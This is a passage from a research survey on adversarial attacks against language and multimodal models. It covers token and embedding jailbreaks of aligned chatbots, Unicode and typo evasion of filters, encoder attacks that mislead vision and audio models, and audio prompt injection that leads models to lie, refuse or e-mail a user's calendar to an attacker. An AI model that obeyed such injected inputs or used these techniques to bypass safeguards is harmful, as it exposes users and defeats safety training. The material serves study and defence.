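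The maximum entropy filter made fewer mistakes on ordinary e-mail, but it was easier to defeat by testing words on it because it gave some words very large weights. Nearly all the spam it had blocked got through after up to 100 words from the quicker search were added. When Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on padded spam, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, because a word stops being a sign of legitimate e-mail once spammers overuse it.

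### A sentence that looks like the answer

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used addition to test whether a model understands what it reads. The models answered questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia by picking out a stretch of the paragraph. The attack adds one sentence at the end, built like this:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
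2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

Five people edit each sentence, producing up to five versions. The attacker tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A reader will notice an odd sentence at the end of the paragraph, but it is about a different company and doesn't change the correct answer.

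In another example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered "John Elway". After the attack added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The added sentences lowered the average score across 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding a randomly chosen approved sentence, without querying the model, still lowered it to about 47.

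People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because the attack keeps the worst result from up to five versions and so also counts their ordinary mistakes. With just one added sentence, chosen at random, people scored 89.2. The added sentence was the source of 96.6% of the wrong answers given by the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, compared with 27.3% of people's wrong answers.

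Jia and Liang distinguish two faults. An oversensitive model treats inputs with the same meaning as different, as an image classifier does when an invisible perturbation changes the label it assigns. An overstable model treats inputs with different meanings as the same. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words, but only the first could answer a question about Tesla. Synonym swaps test for oversensitivity, and added sentences test for overstability.

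Adding a sentence also avoids much of the difficulty of preserving meaning. An attacker who swaps synonyms needs the meaning to stay the same, but one who adds a sentence needs it to mean something different from the question, and most edits change the meaning. In 100 successful attacks, Jia and Liang found only one added sentence that could be read as answering the question. That attack had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which didn't change the meaning enough.

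A second attack searched for any ten words that would mislead the model, without requiring them to be grammatical. The average score of the four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. The gibberish was more specific to the model it targeted. On other models, scores were between 25 and 61, compared with 32 to 40 for the grammatical sentences.

Training on attacked paragraphs raised one model's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

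### Typing errors

A misspelling is a much smaller edit than an extra sentence. Readers usually know which word the writer meant, so they give the same answer despite the error, but the model may no longer receive that word. A filter that counts whole words and was not trained on "vi@gra" has no weight for it, so the word adds nothing to the score. A language model that normally reads "terrible" as one token might receive "terribel" as three unfamiliar pieces, each with its own embedding.

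Readers can't correct a typing error that produces another word. "The offer is now valid" and "The offer is not valid" differ by one letter, and readers would have no reason to suspect a typing error in the second. Counting changed letters is therefore no safer than counting changed words.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested a black-box attack that used misspellings against spam filters for text messages. They listed the 500 most frequent keywords in a large collection of spam and allowed at most one changed character in each. The program could delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, insert a letter or a space, or replace "o" with "0". It left web addresses and phone numbers unchanged because victims need them to reply to the scam.

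The targets included three phone apps, three online services and a number of published models. All were vulnerable to messages with alterations such as misspellings and hidden characters. Many were weak even without an attack. The apps missed 8%, 24% and 27% of ordinary spam, and the online services, designed for e-mail or general text, missed between 17% and 85%. The service that missed 17% also flagged 65% of legitimate messages as spam.

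*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) tested the effect of replacing letters with similar-looking ones on several language tasks. It reported that the models' performance dropped substantially, while people were affected only mildly or not at all. The attacker needs to know only a language's letters, so the same method works in many languages.

### The same text on the screen

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers, one for each character. Unicode, the standard list of these numbers, had 143,859 characters in 2021, including many that look alike and some that don't appear on the screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this list to make text that looks the same to a reader but reaches the model as a different sequence. They tested four kinds of change:

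| Change | What the reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | nothing new | an extra character, which may split a word |
| Look-alike character, or homoglyph | the same letter, or nearly | a letter from another alphabet |
| Reordering | the text in its normal order | the text in a different, stored order |
| Deletion | nothing new | an extra letter followed by a backspace |

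Reordering relies on control characters that Unicode provides for mixing English with languages written from right to left, such as Arabic. In one example, the screen showed an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were 4321. The model translated the stored text correctly, so the account number in its French translation was 4321.

This black-box attack starts with 32 random sets of changes and improves them over up to ten rounds, using a genetic algorithm much like those used on speech clips and film reviews. The researchers varied the limit on the number of changes from zero to five. Three of the four kinds of change reduced the performance of IBM's abusive-language detector by up to 75%. Another test used a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With five changes, up to 80.0% of targeted attacks succeeded,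 and 79.6% did when the attacker saw only the label. About a third would have succeeded with no changes, because the researchers tried all three labels as targets, including the correct one.

These attacks are the closest that text comes to an imperceptible perturbation. Invisible characters normally leave every pixel on the screen unchanged, which is a stricter standard than the one-level change to the panda photograph. Homoglyphs can look slightly different from the characters they replace, depending on the font. The model still receives different symbols, however, whereas an image model receives slightly different numbers. The budget of five is also a poor measure of what a reader would notice, since an attacker could add hundreds of invisible characters. When Boucher and colleagues put 250 of them into a Google search for "The meaning of life", the number of results fell from about 990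 million to none. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used similar encoding tricks to manipulate results on Google and Bing.

Criminals used this method before these studies. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security company Avanan discovered in late 2018 that phishers were putting invisible characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's checks on Office 365.

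The altered characters also have to reach the target. Salman and colleagues sent ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone, over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones. Reordering failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character. Deletions are often impractical too, since most programs don't copy deleted text.

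There is little evidence on current language models. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tests how well OpenAI's GPT models understand source code altered with the same four kinds of change. A search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how well leading language models tolerate misspellings or hidden characters, so the success rates from 2021 may not apply to them.

### Cleaning the input

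Hidden characters are easier to remove than a perturbation in a photograph, because the text on the screen shows what the model should receive, whereas the original pixel values are unknown. Software can therefore normalise the input by converting different encodings of the same visible text into one standard form. It can discard invisible characters, remove text erased by deletion characters, put the text into its displayed order and replace homoglyphs with the usual letters.

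Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models that Boucher and colleagues tested, perhaps because the software that splits text into tokens ignored them, or because the training data contained them.

Boucher and colleagues also tried a more general defence, which turns the text into a picture and reads it back with character-recognition software. On an English-to-French translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs. But the software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the model's translation score on that text by 6.2%.

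Stripping out all invisible characters also damages legitimate text, because some scripts use them to control how letters join. Homoglyphs are the hardest to clean up, since a complete table of look-alikes would have to cover an enormous number of characters. Training on other attacks doesn't solve this problem. Salman and colleagues found that a filter trained on altered messages resisted new alterations of a similar kind almost completely, but remained much weaker against homoglyphs that were not in its training data.

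## The same language model attacked through text and through images

Attacks on images look far stronger than attacks on text, but most published results are hard to compare. An image classifier and a spam filter differ in design, training and task as well as in the kind of input they take. Multimodal models allow a fairer comparison because many are ordinary language models with an image encoder attached, so an attacker can attack the same language model through either input.

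In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used both text and images to attack aligned chatbots, which developers had trained to be helpful and to avoid harmful output. They had access to the models' parameters and tried to make each chatbot use a toxic phrase. The inputs didn't have to look normal to a person, so the text could be gibberish and the picture could be random noise. These attacks are therefore jailbreaks rather than adversarial examples in the narrow sense, although they use the same optimisation methods.

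### Thirty tokens of text

A chatbot has no single score for "toxic reply". Carlini and colleagues instead maximised the probability that the reply would begin with a chosen phrase of one to three tokens. For an input x and a phrase made of the tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃, the attacker's problem is:

> maximise log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + log P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂)

The second term is calculated as if the reply already contained the first token, and the third as if it contained the first two. The model can compute all three in a single pass, whereas generating a full reply to check would take one pass per token. Controlling the beginning of the reply was usually enough, because a chatbot that started with harmful text tended to continue with more.

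The attackers could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after an ordinary question. The chat software then added a marker, which the attackers couldn't alter, to open the chatbot's turn. In earlier studies, attackers had controlled the tokens immediately before the output, which makes an attack much easier.

The researchers tried two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA, on GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna. GPT-2 is an older language model without chat training or alignment. The version of LLaMA they used could chat, but nobody had tried to align it. Vicuna is an aligned version of LLaMA. A trial succeeded if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

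| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The best result on Vicuna was 8%, which may be slightly too high because the check only tested for the phrase. One reply that counted as toxic opened with abuse and then described it as a joke. ARCA reached 61% on LLaMA, so Vicuna's alignment training seemed to have worked as a defence.

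### A test with known answers

Another possible explanation was that Vicuna had plenty of weaknesses and the searches had missed them. To find out how good the searches were, Carlini and colleagues tested them on problems known to have a solution.

They took snippets of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama". They then put up to a million random short strings in front of the snippet, one at a time, and recorded which token came next. If the string opens a bracket just before "Barack", for example, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead of writing "Obama". They chose as the target a token that came up only about once in a million strings. They therefore knew that at least one string produced the target, and a search method passed if it found that string or any other that worked.

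The known solutions were 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens long. The researchers first gave the search methods the same number of tokens, then let them use more:

| Tokens the search could use | Problems ARCA solved | Problems GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

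ARCA missed almost nine out of ten solutions, and more than two-thirds even with ten times as many tokens. If one string in a million works, a million random guesses will find at least one about 63% of the time. Guessing on that scale takes so much computation that the researchers ran the test only on GPT-2.

The pass rates don't show how many successful strings ARCA missed on Vicuna. The targets were harmless tokens, and the problems were evidently harder than the original task, since ARCA had made the same GPT-2 produce toxic phrases in 67% to 84% of trials. But ARCA usually failed to find solutions known to exist, so its failures on Vicuna don't show that there were none to find. The 8% therefore reflects the limits of the search at least as much as the chatbot's resistance, and Vicuna's robustness remained unproven.

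### The same chatbot given a picture

A multimodal model computes a picture's embeddings from its pixels, so every step from the pixels to the probabilities of the reply has a gradient. The attackers could therefore use projected gradient descent, as they would on an image classifier.

They started from an image of random noise and ran the attack for up to 500 steps, with a perturbation budget too large to limit it. As before, they aimed to make the model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase.

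| Multimodal model | Attack success rate | Average Euclidean change to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| Mini GPT-4, trained to follow instructions | 100% | 2.51 |
| Mini GPT-4, also trained on human ratings | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA are both built on Vicuna. Mini GPT-4's developers left Vicuna's parameters unchanged, so its 100% attack success rate is the best one to compare with the 8% for text attacks. LLaVA's developers trained Vicuna further, which may have weakened its restrictions. The paper calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the others, but the distances in its table differ by a factor of only about three to four and a half.

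In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues used small perturbations to images to make LLaVA give a chosen output, leak other parts of its input, override its safety training or treat false statements as true. Each kind of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) gives a text attack and an image attack on MiniGPT-4 the same amount of space in the input, which makes them fairer to compare. The model turns each picture into 32 embeddings, so the text attack replaced the picture with 32 tokens that the attacker could choose freely. Both attacks aimed to make the same 66 harmful sentences more likely and ran for 5,000 rounds. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and was still weaker.

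### Why it is hard to search over tokens

Vicuna's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so an attacker who can choose 20 tokens has 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible strings. Changing just one of the 20 tokens allows 640,000 swaps, and measuring the effect of each would take a separate run of the model.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effects of all the swaps at once. Their method treats a token as a long list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing token a with token b changes entry a from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is:

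> change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Here x_a and x_b are the two entries. Suppose the slope is 0.4 for the current token, "dull", and −0.9 for "bright". Replacing "dull" with "bright" should then change the loss by about −0.9 − 0.4 = −1.3. A single backpropagation pass gives the attacker the slopes for every token at every position, and therefore all 640,000 estimates.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one token to the other. That is reasonable for a pixel that moves by one level in 255, but a token swap is a jump to a different embedding. Suppose an embedding consists of a single number e, and the loss the attacker wants to reduce is (e − 1)². The current token has e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The attacker can replace it with one of two others:

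| Replacement | Its value of e | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Token C | 3 | −6 | +3 |

Token C looks best by this estimate, but choosing it makes the attack worse. An attacker who could move e freely would take small steps, recompute the slope after each one and stop near 1. Small steps are impossible with tokens here because no token lies between 0 and 1.

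HotFlip was designed to fool a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time, and it did so well. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" changed the classifier's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. The attack could change up to 10% of a story's characters, and it kept the ten most promising versions at each step. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer.

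With the estimate, making ten changes to a story of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 takes about 100 gradient computations, whereas measuring every swap directly would take about 1.4 million runs. When the attackers restricted word swaps to those that preserve the meaning, as in synonym attacks on film reviews, they could fool a classifier that reads whole words on only 2% of the test sentences.

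A news classifier has only four possible answers, so a rough estimate may be good enough to find one of the many swaps that work. The estimate has to be more accurate to make an aligned chatbot begin with a particular phrase. According to Carlini and colleagues, ARCA generalises and outperforms HotFlip, but it still failed most of their tests.

### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can skip the tokens and change the embeddings directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, did this to Llama 2 7B chat, an aligned chatbot from Meta. They used the signs of the gradient to change all the attacked embeddings at once, without limiting the size of the changes, until the chatbot began to agree to a harmful request. This worked for every request in their test set and took an average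 of 8.8 forward and backward passes through the model. Searches over tokens needed several orders of magnitude more passes. The chatbot did not always give a usable answer after agreeing, and sometimes repeated the same phrase.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, extended the attack to more models and found that one added embedding was often enough. The success rate depended on which replies they counted. On Llama 2, it was 68.5% in one setting when they checked only the first point where the chatbot began to agree, but 100% when they counted a harmful reply at any point during the optimisation. By the second measure, the attack also reached 100% on the other models, except on Vicuna with a single embedding, where it reached 99.4%. The check looked for phrases typical of a refusal, so a nonsensical reply could also pass as harmful.

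Chat services accept text, not embeddings, so this attack mainly matters for models whose parameters are public. Anyone with the parameters could also retrain the model to remove its restrictions, but the 2024 study found that attacking the embeddings took less computing and worked at least as well. Developers can train a model to withstand such attacks, though with mixed results.

To use one of these embeddings against a chat service, the attacker would first have to turn it back into tokens. In a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, one of the researchers who later made token search work notes that an optimised embedding practically never matches a real token. The equivalent step for an image is easy, because rounding moves each pixel by at most half a level.

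Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, attacked reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They optimised one embedding so that the model would keep writing words such as "Wait" and "But" and never finish. The embedding, placed in front of 50 maths problems, made R1-Llama run to the limit of 4,000 tokens every time, compared with 2% of the time normally. The effect disappeared when they replaced the embedding with the nearest token.

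They then tried to make the embedding more tolerant of being moved. Adding random noise during the optimisation produced an embedding that worked despite noise ten times as large as the usual spread of the model's embedding values, but it still failed once converted to a token. Converting to the nearest token every 300 steps and then continuing the optimisation didn't help, nor did using other measures of distance. These tests converted only one embedding, so the only possible replacements were single tokens from the vocabulary. Perhaps no single token could have had the same effect, but a longer string might.

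### Capacity and continuity

Pictures and embeddings are continuous, and they also give the attacker far more options than text does. Choosing one of 32,000 tokens gives about 15 bits, so 30 tokens give about 450. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. Qi and colleagues matched the number of positions used by the picture and the text, but this difference remains. By their count, a picture that takes up 32 positions has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible versions, against at most 10¹²⁸ for 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000. The image attacks might therefore have worked better because gradients work on pixels, because a picture has more possible versions, or both.

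Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tried to separate the two. He measured how many tokens of output an attacker could dictate exactly by changing a given amount of the input. In the continuous attacks, he varied the number of embeddings the attacker controlled (a), the share of the values in each that the attacker could change (f) and the number of different texts on which the same perturbation had to work (n). The results fitted a simple rule:

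> longest output the attacker can dictate = κ × a × f / n

The constant κ differs between models. Halving the share of values that the attacker can change halves the length of the output they control. The attack is just as continuous as before, so capacity matters separately from continuity.

Fort also compared attacks on embeddings with attacks on tokens, using Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. For the token attack, he tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the best one and moved on to the next position.

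| What the attacker changes | Bits per position | Positions needed per output token | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 8,192 | 0.04 | 21.7 |
| Tokens | 15.6 | 8 | 8.3 |

An attacker could control about 24 output tokens by changing one embedding, but had to swap about eight input tokens to control one output token. An embedding therefore gave about 200 times as much control as a token, but it also has about 525 times as many bits, so tokens gave more control per bit. Fort suggests that this is because the model was trained on tokens and never saw arbitrary embeddings. He also thinks that the model may not use all 16 bits in each value of an embedding. If it used only about six, the two attacks would be equally efficient.

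These measurements suggest that having too few tokens to work with wasn't the main reason the text attacks on Vicuna failed. On Pythia-70M, an attacker had to replace about 12 input tokens to control one output token, 17 to control two and 33 to control four. Carlini and colleagues allowed 30 tokens for phrases of one to three tokens, which should have been roughly enough. The comparison is loose, because Pythia-70M is tiny and had not been trained to refuse anything.

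The bigger difference was in how much computation the search required. Trying all 50,304 tokens at each of 12 positions takes about 600,000 runs of the model, while the embedding attack took 300 gradient steps. The longer search is practical on a model with 70 million parameters but much less so on one with billions. Capacity seems to explain how much output an attacker can control, while continuity seems to explain how much computation it takes to find an input that controls it.

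### Token search that worked

Carlini and colleagues had conjectured that a better search would break aligned chatbots through text alone. They reasoned that image attacks had already produced embeddings that break these models, and that existing text searches missed solutions known to exist. The first point supported the conjecture but didn't prove it, because an image can produce embeddings that no string of tokens can.

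Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture with a search that uses only real tokens. It uses gradients like HotFlip's only to suggest swaps, then runs the model to measure how well they work. Schwinn and colleagues cite success rates of 99.0% on Vicuna and 56.0% on Llama 2. The better search overcame Vicuna's apparent resistance to text attacks, but the rise from 8% to 99.0% exaggerates the improvement because the two studies counted different things as success. Zou's group asked for something harmful and tried to get the chatbot to agree, while Carlini's required a specific toxic phrase in reply to an ordinary question.

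The same strings often worked on closed chatbots whose parameters the attackers had never seen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the speaker said that his demonstration worked on GPT-3.5 about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to attack. He didn't know why the attacks transferred, but thought the most likely reason was that the models had learned from similar text. Ilyas and colleagues had explained transfer between image classifiers in much the same way.

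All these success rates are for chatbots from 2023, so they don't measure how well automated text attacks work on current ones. The shortcut through embeddings was still unreliable in late 2025, when Zhang and colleagues called converting embeddings into tokens a critical open challenge. For closed models, they proposed sending queries to search for the tokens directly, which would avoid the conversion.

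## Attacks on current models that see and hear

When a model answers in sentences, an attacker can aim for a false description of a picture, a link to a fraudulent website or an e-mail that the user never asked for, instead of a label from a list. The attacker still changes pixels or sound samples by following a gradient, but now has to decide which part of the model to attack. Researchers also have to decide when a free-form answer counts as a successful attack.

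### Attacking only the encoder

A multimodal model usually has an encoder, which turns the picture or sound into embeddings, and a much larger language model, which reads them. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, left the language model out of the attack. They picked a second picture showing what they wanted the model to describe, then altered the first picture until the encoder produced similar embeddings for both:

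> minimise the mean squared difference between E(x′) and E(z) such that no pixel value changes by more than ε

Here E is the encoder, x′ is the altered picture and z is the second picture. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (0.2, 0.9) for a tank and (0.8, 0.1) for an ambulance. The mean squared difference is (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5. If the attacker alters the tank picture so that its embedding becomes (0.7, 0.2), the difference falls to 0.01. The language model receives only the embedding, so it describes something like an ambulance.

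In the paper's main example, the open model Granite-Vision-3.2-2B described a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255. The attacker needs white-box access only to the encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models tested, so the attack takes much less computation than one on the whole model.

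The researchers then paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets, so an attack might have to make a model mistake a dog in a meadow for a bedside lamp. A small language model compared one-sentence descriptions to determine whether each attack had worked.

| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
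| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

An untargeted attack succeeded if the new description differed in content from the original. A model can describe one photograph in several ways, so a strict judge would count some harmless differences as successes. A budget of 0.20 allows changes of up to 51 levels, which were plainly visible on Lu and colleagues' printed stop signs, although the paper calls its perturbations imperceptible. The low success rates for Phi-3.5-Vision may mean that its encoder is robust, or that 50 steps of this attack were not enough.

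Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two whole models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They used untargeted projected gradient descent with full white-box access and measured how many of 500 questions about pictures each model still answered correctly:

| Budget (levels out of 255) | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
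| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama lost less accuracy than LLaVA, particularly under large budgets, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on the full set of questions, so the model was probably not set up properly, as they partly acknowledge. With a budget of 8, Llama also lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers, while LLaVA lost about a tenth.

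Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget grew from 8 to 128, even though a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Some of the difference could be sampling error, but the search probably also missed perturbations that would have worked. Even with a budget of 255, which lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, LLaVA got 51.4% of the questions right. Either the attack was poor or the model could guess many answers from the question alone.

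Some companies and researchers use multimodal models to score pictures, which gives attackers another target. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) altered 750 AI-generated pictures to make a model more likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether a picture matched its caption. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. With LLaVA-1.5-7B as the judge, the average score rose from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100 when the score was the model's probability of saying "Yes". When the same model had to write out a rating, the score under one set of instructions rose only from 89.2 to 89.9. The attack optimised the first measure almost directly, so the second is a better test of whether the model's overall judgement had changed.

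### One noise for many recordings

The encoder attack also works on sound. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes an attack on Qwen2-Audio, an open model that processes sound with the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The researchers synthesised a spoken command, computed its embeddings, and searched for a perturbation that would push the embeddings of any recording towards those of the command. They averaged over many recordings during the search, so they needed only one perturbation per command.

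The researchers tested each perturbation on three collections of speech from people whose voices weren't used to train it. On average, the model's transcript exactly matched "unlock the door" for 92.6% of recordings. The wake phrase "Hey Qwen" was harder to produce, at 72.8%, even though the researchers accepted several spellings. Random noise of the same size never worked. The researchers didn't test whether the transcripts would open a real door lock.

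The attack could change each audio sample by at most 0.02, or 2% of full scale. In a recording that peaks at half of full scale, that is 4% of the peak, or −28 dB. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were quieter, averaging −31 dB, and two-thirds of listeners still noticed noise, so people would probably hear this perturbation too.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

When a user asks an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a song, someone who has altered the recording beforehand may be able to make the assistant do something else. This is prompt injection through sound. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a version they call AudioHijack. They assume that the attacker has the model's parameters and can alter the recording, but cannot see or change the user's request.

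The attack makes the model write a chosen sentence, such as a claim that the recording is empty or an announcement that it will now search the web. Language models tend to continue as they have begun, so one that has announced a search is likely to carry it out. The attacker solves roughly this problem:

> minimise E_c[ loss(M(x′, c), r) ] + α · (audible change) + β · (missing attention)

Here c is the user's request, r is the sentence the attacker wants, and M(x′, c) is the model's reply to the request and the altered recording. E_c averages over 100 sample requests, as expectation over transformation does with camera angles. Without the averaging, attacks built for a single pair of requests worked on only 18% to 65% of new ones, depending on the goal and the settings.

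The last term concerns attention, which determines how much each earlier part of the input affects the next token a language model writes. In failed attacks, the model tended to attend to the user's request instead of the recording. The added term penalises the attacker whenever the recording gets too little attention, and it raised the success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points over averaging alone.

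Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming not to hear the recording
- refusing an ordinary request
- stating a falsehood
- passing on a fraudulent link
- adopting a different persona
- misusing tools, such as a program that sends e-mail

Average success rates on requests the attack had not been trained on ranged from 79% to 96%. The first five kinds were tested on all 13 models, but only three of the models could use tools. The most elaborate attack made a model read the user's calendar and e-mail the entries to the attacker. It succeeded in 95% of trials on Ultravox and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending anything.

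Most tests used 15-second recordings. When the researchers altered only 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording, the attack's success rate on the smallest model fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. Someone who uploads a long podcast could therefore be attacked through a small altered part of it.

To hide the changes, the attack gives the recording a slight, constantly varying echo instead of adding noise. The result differed from a version with an ordinary echo by about 3% to 4% of the recording's strength. That figure excludes the echo itself, which a listener who knew the original might notice. The paper calls the result imperceptible based on automatic measures, and its ethics statement says no human subjects took part. Qin and colleagues had made a similar claim about attacks on speech recognisers, but they tested it on 80 listeners.

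An attacker may also want to make a model keep generating output. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made two open speech models generate silence until they reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, which wastes the operator's computing power. The attack was white-box and worked on 87% of recordings with one model and 84% with the other. Its budget was 0.0001, or about three of the 32,768 steps between silence and full volume in a 16-bit recording. The attack is far quieter than the other attacks on sound, perhaps because the attacker doesn't need the model to say anything in particular.

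### When the model turns sound into tokens

Three of the 13 models in the AudioHijack study reduce sound to discrete tokens, and a fourth uses both tokens and continuous embeddings. The encoder computes continuous features for each short piece of sound. The model then finds the closest entry in a fixed list of reference vectors, called a codebook, and passes on only that entry's number.

This step blocks the gradient. Suppose the feature is a single number, 0.40, and the codebook has entries at 0 and 1. The feature maps to the nearer entry, 0. If the attacker raises the feature to 0.45, it still maps to 0 and the model's reply doesn't change, so the measured slope is zero. The attacker can't tell from this slope that raising the feature to 0.51 would switch the token.

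Ignoring the step when computing the gradient, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression, fails here because the encoder's features and the language model's embeddings are vectors of different lengths. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the hard choice with a weighted mixture of entries when computing the gradient, giving closer entries more weight. In the example, the entry at 1 might get a weight of 0.450 when the feature is 0.40 and 0.475 when it is 0.45. Because the weights change smoothly, the attacker can work out which way to change the input. They also added random noise to the weights to imitate sampling one entry at a time. They kept the hard choice when computing the model's reply, so the attack was always tested on the tokens the model would receive.

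Discrete tokens make sound more like text, but sound is still easier to attack. An attacker who optimises the embeddings of a written prompt has to turn them back into words at the end, which usually destroys the attack. With sound, the attacker optimises the recording itself, and the model converts it into tokens.

The estimate worked well on two of the three models that use only tokens, with average success above 90%, but success on the third, SpeechGPT, was between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success to SpeechGPT's codebook of only 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 16,300 for the other two. This explanation is plausible because fewer tokens give the attacker fewer ways to adjust the input, but it rests on one model that may differ in other ways.

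### What reaches closed models

All these attacks need the parameters of at least the encoder. To test commercial voice agents, Chen and colleagues built recordings on open models, selected 50 that had worked for each kind of misbehaviour, and sent them to three hosted models from Microsoft and Mistral AI:

| Hosted model | Open model used to build the attack | Success, by kind of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
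| Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct | Phi-4-Multimodal | 53% to 98% |
| Voxtral-Mini-latest | Voxtral-Mini | 52% to 97% |
| Voxtral-Small-latest | Voxtral-Mini | 14% to 65% |

The first two are hosted relatives of models the attackers already had, so these results are close to white-box results. Voxtral-Small shares an encoder with Voxtral-Mini but has a different language model. The worst result on that model was for the fraudulent link, probably because a link has to be exact. The researchers used the tool definitions from their own tests and sent the recordings as files rather than playing them through a loudspeaker. They acknowledge that transfer between unrelated model families is still weak.

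Researchers have tested whether attacks transfer to closed models far more widely with images than with audio. Most of these image attacks build on CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. Many multimodal models use CLIP's image encoder or a similar one, so an attacker can alter an image until its embeddings match those of a target picture on several open encoders, and hope that a closed model's encoder responds similarly.

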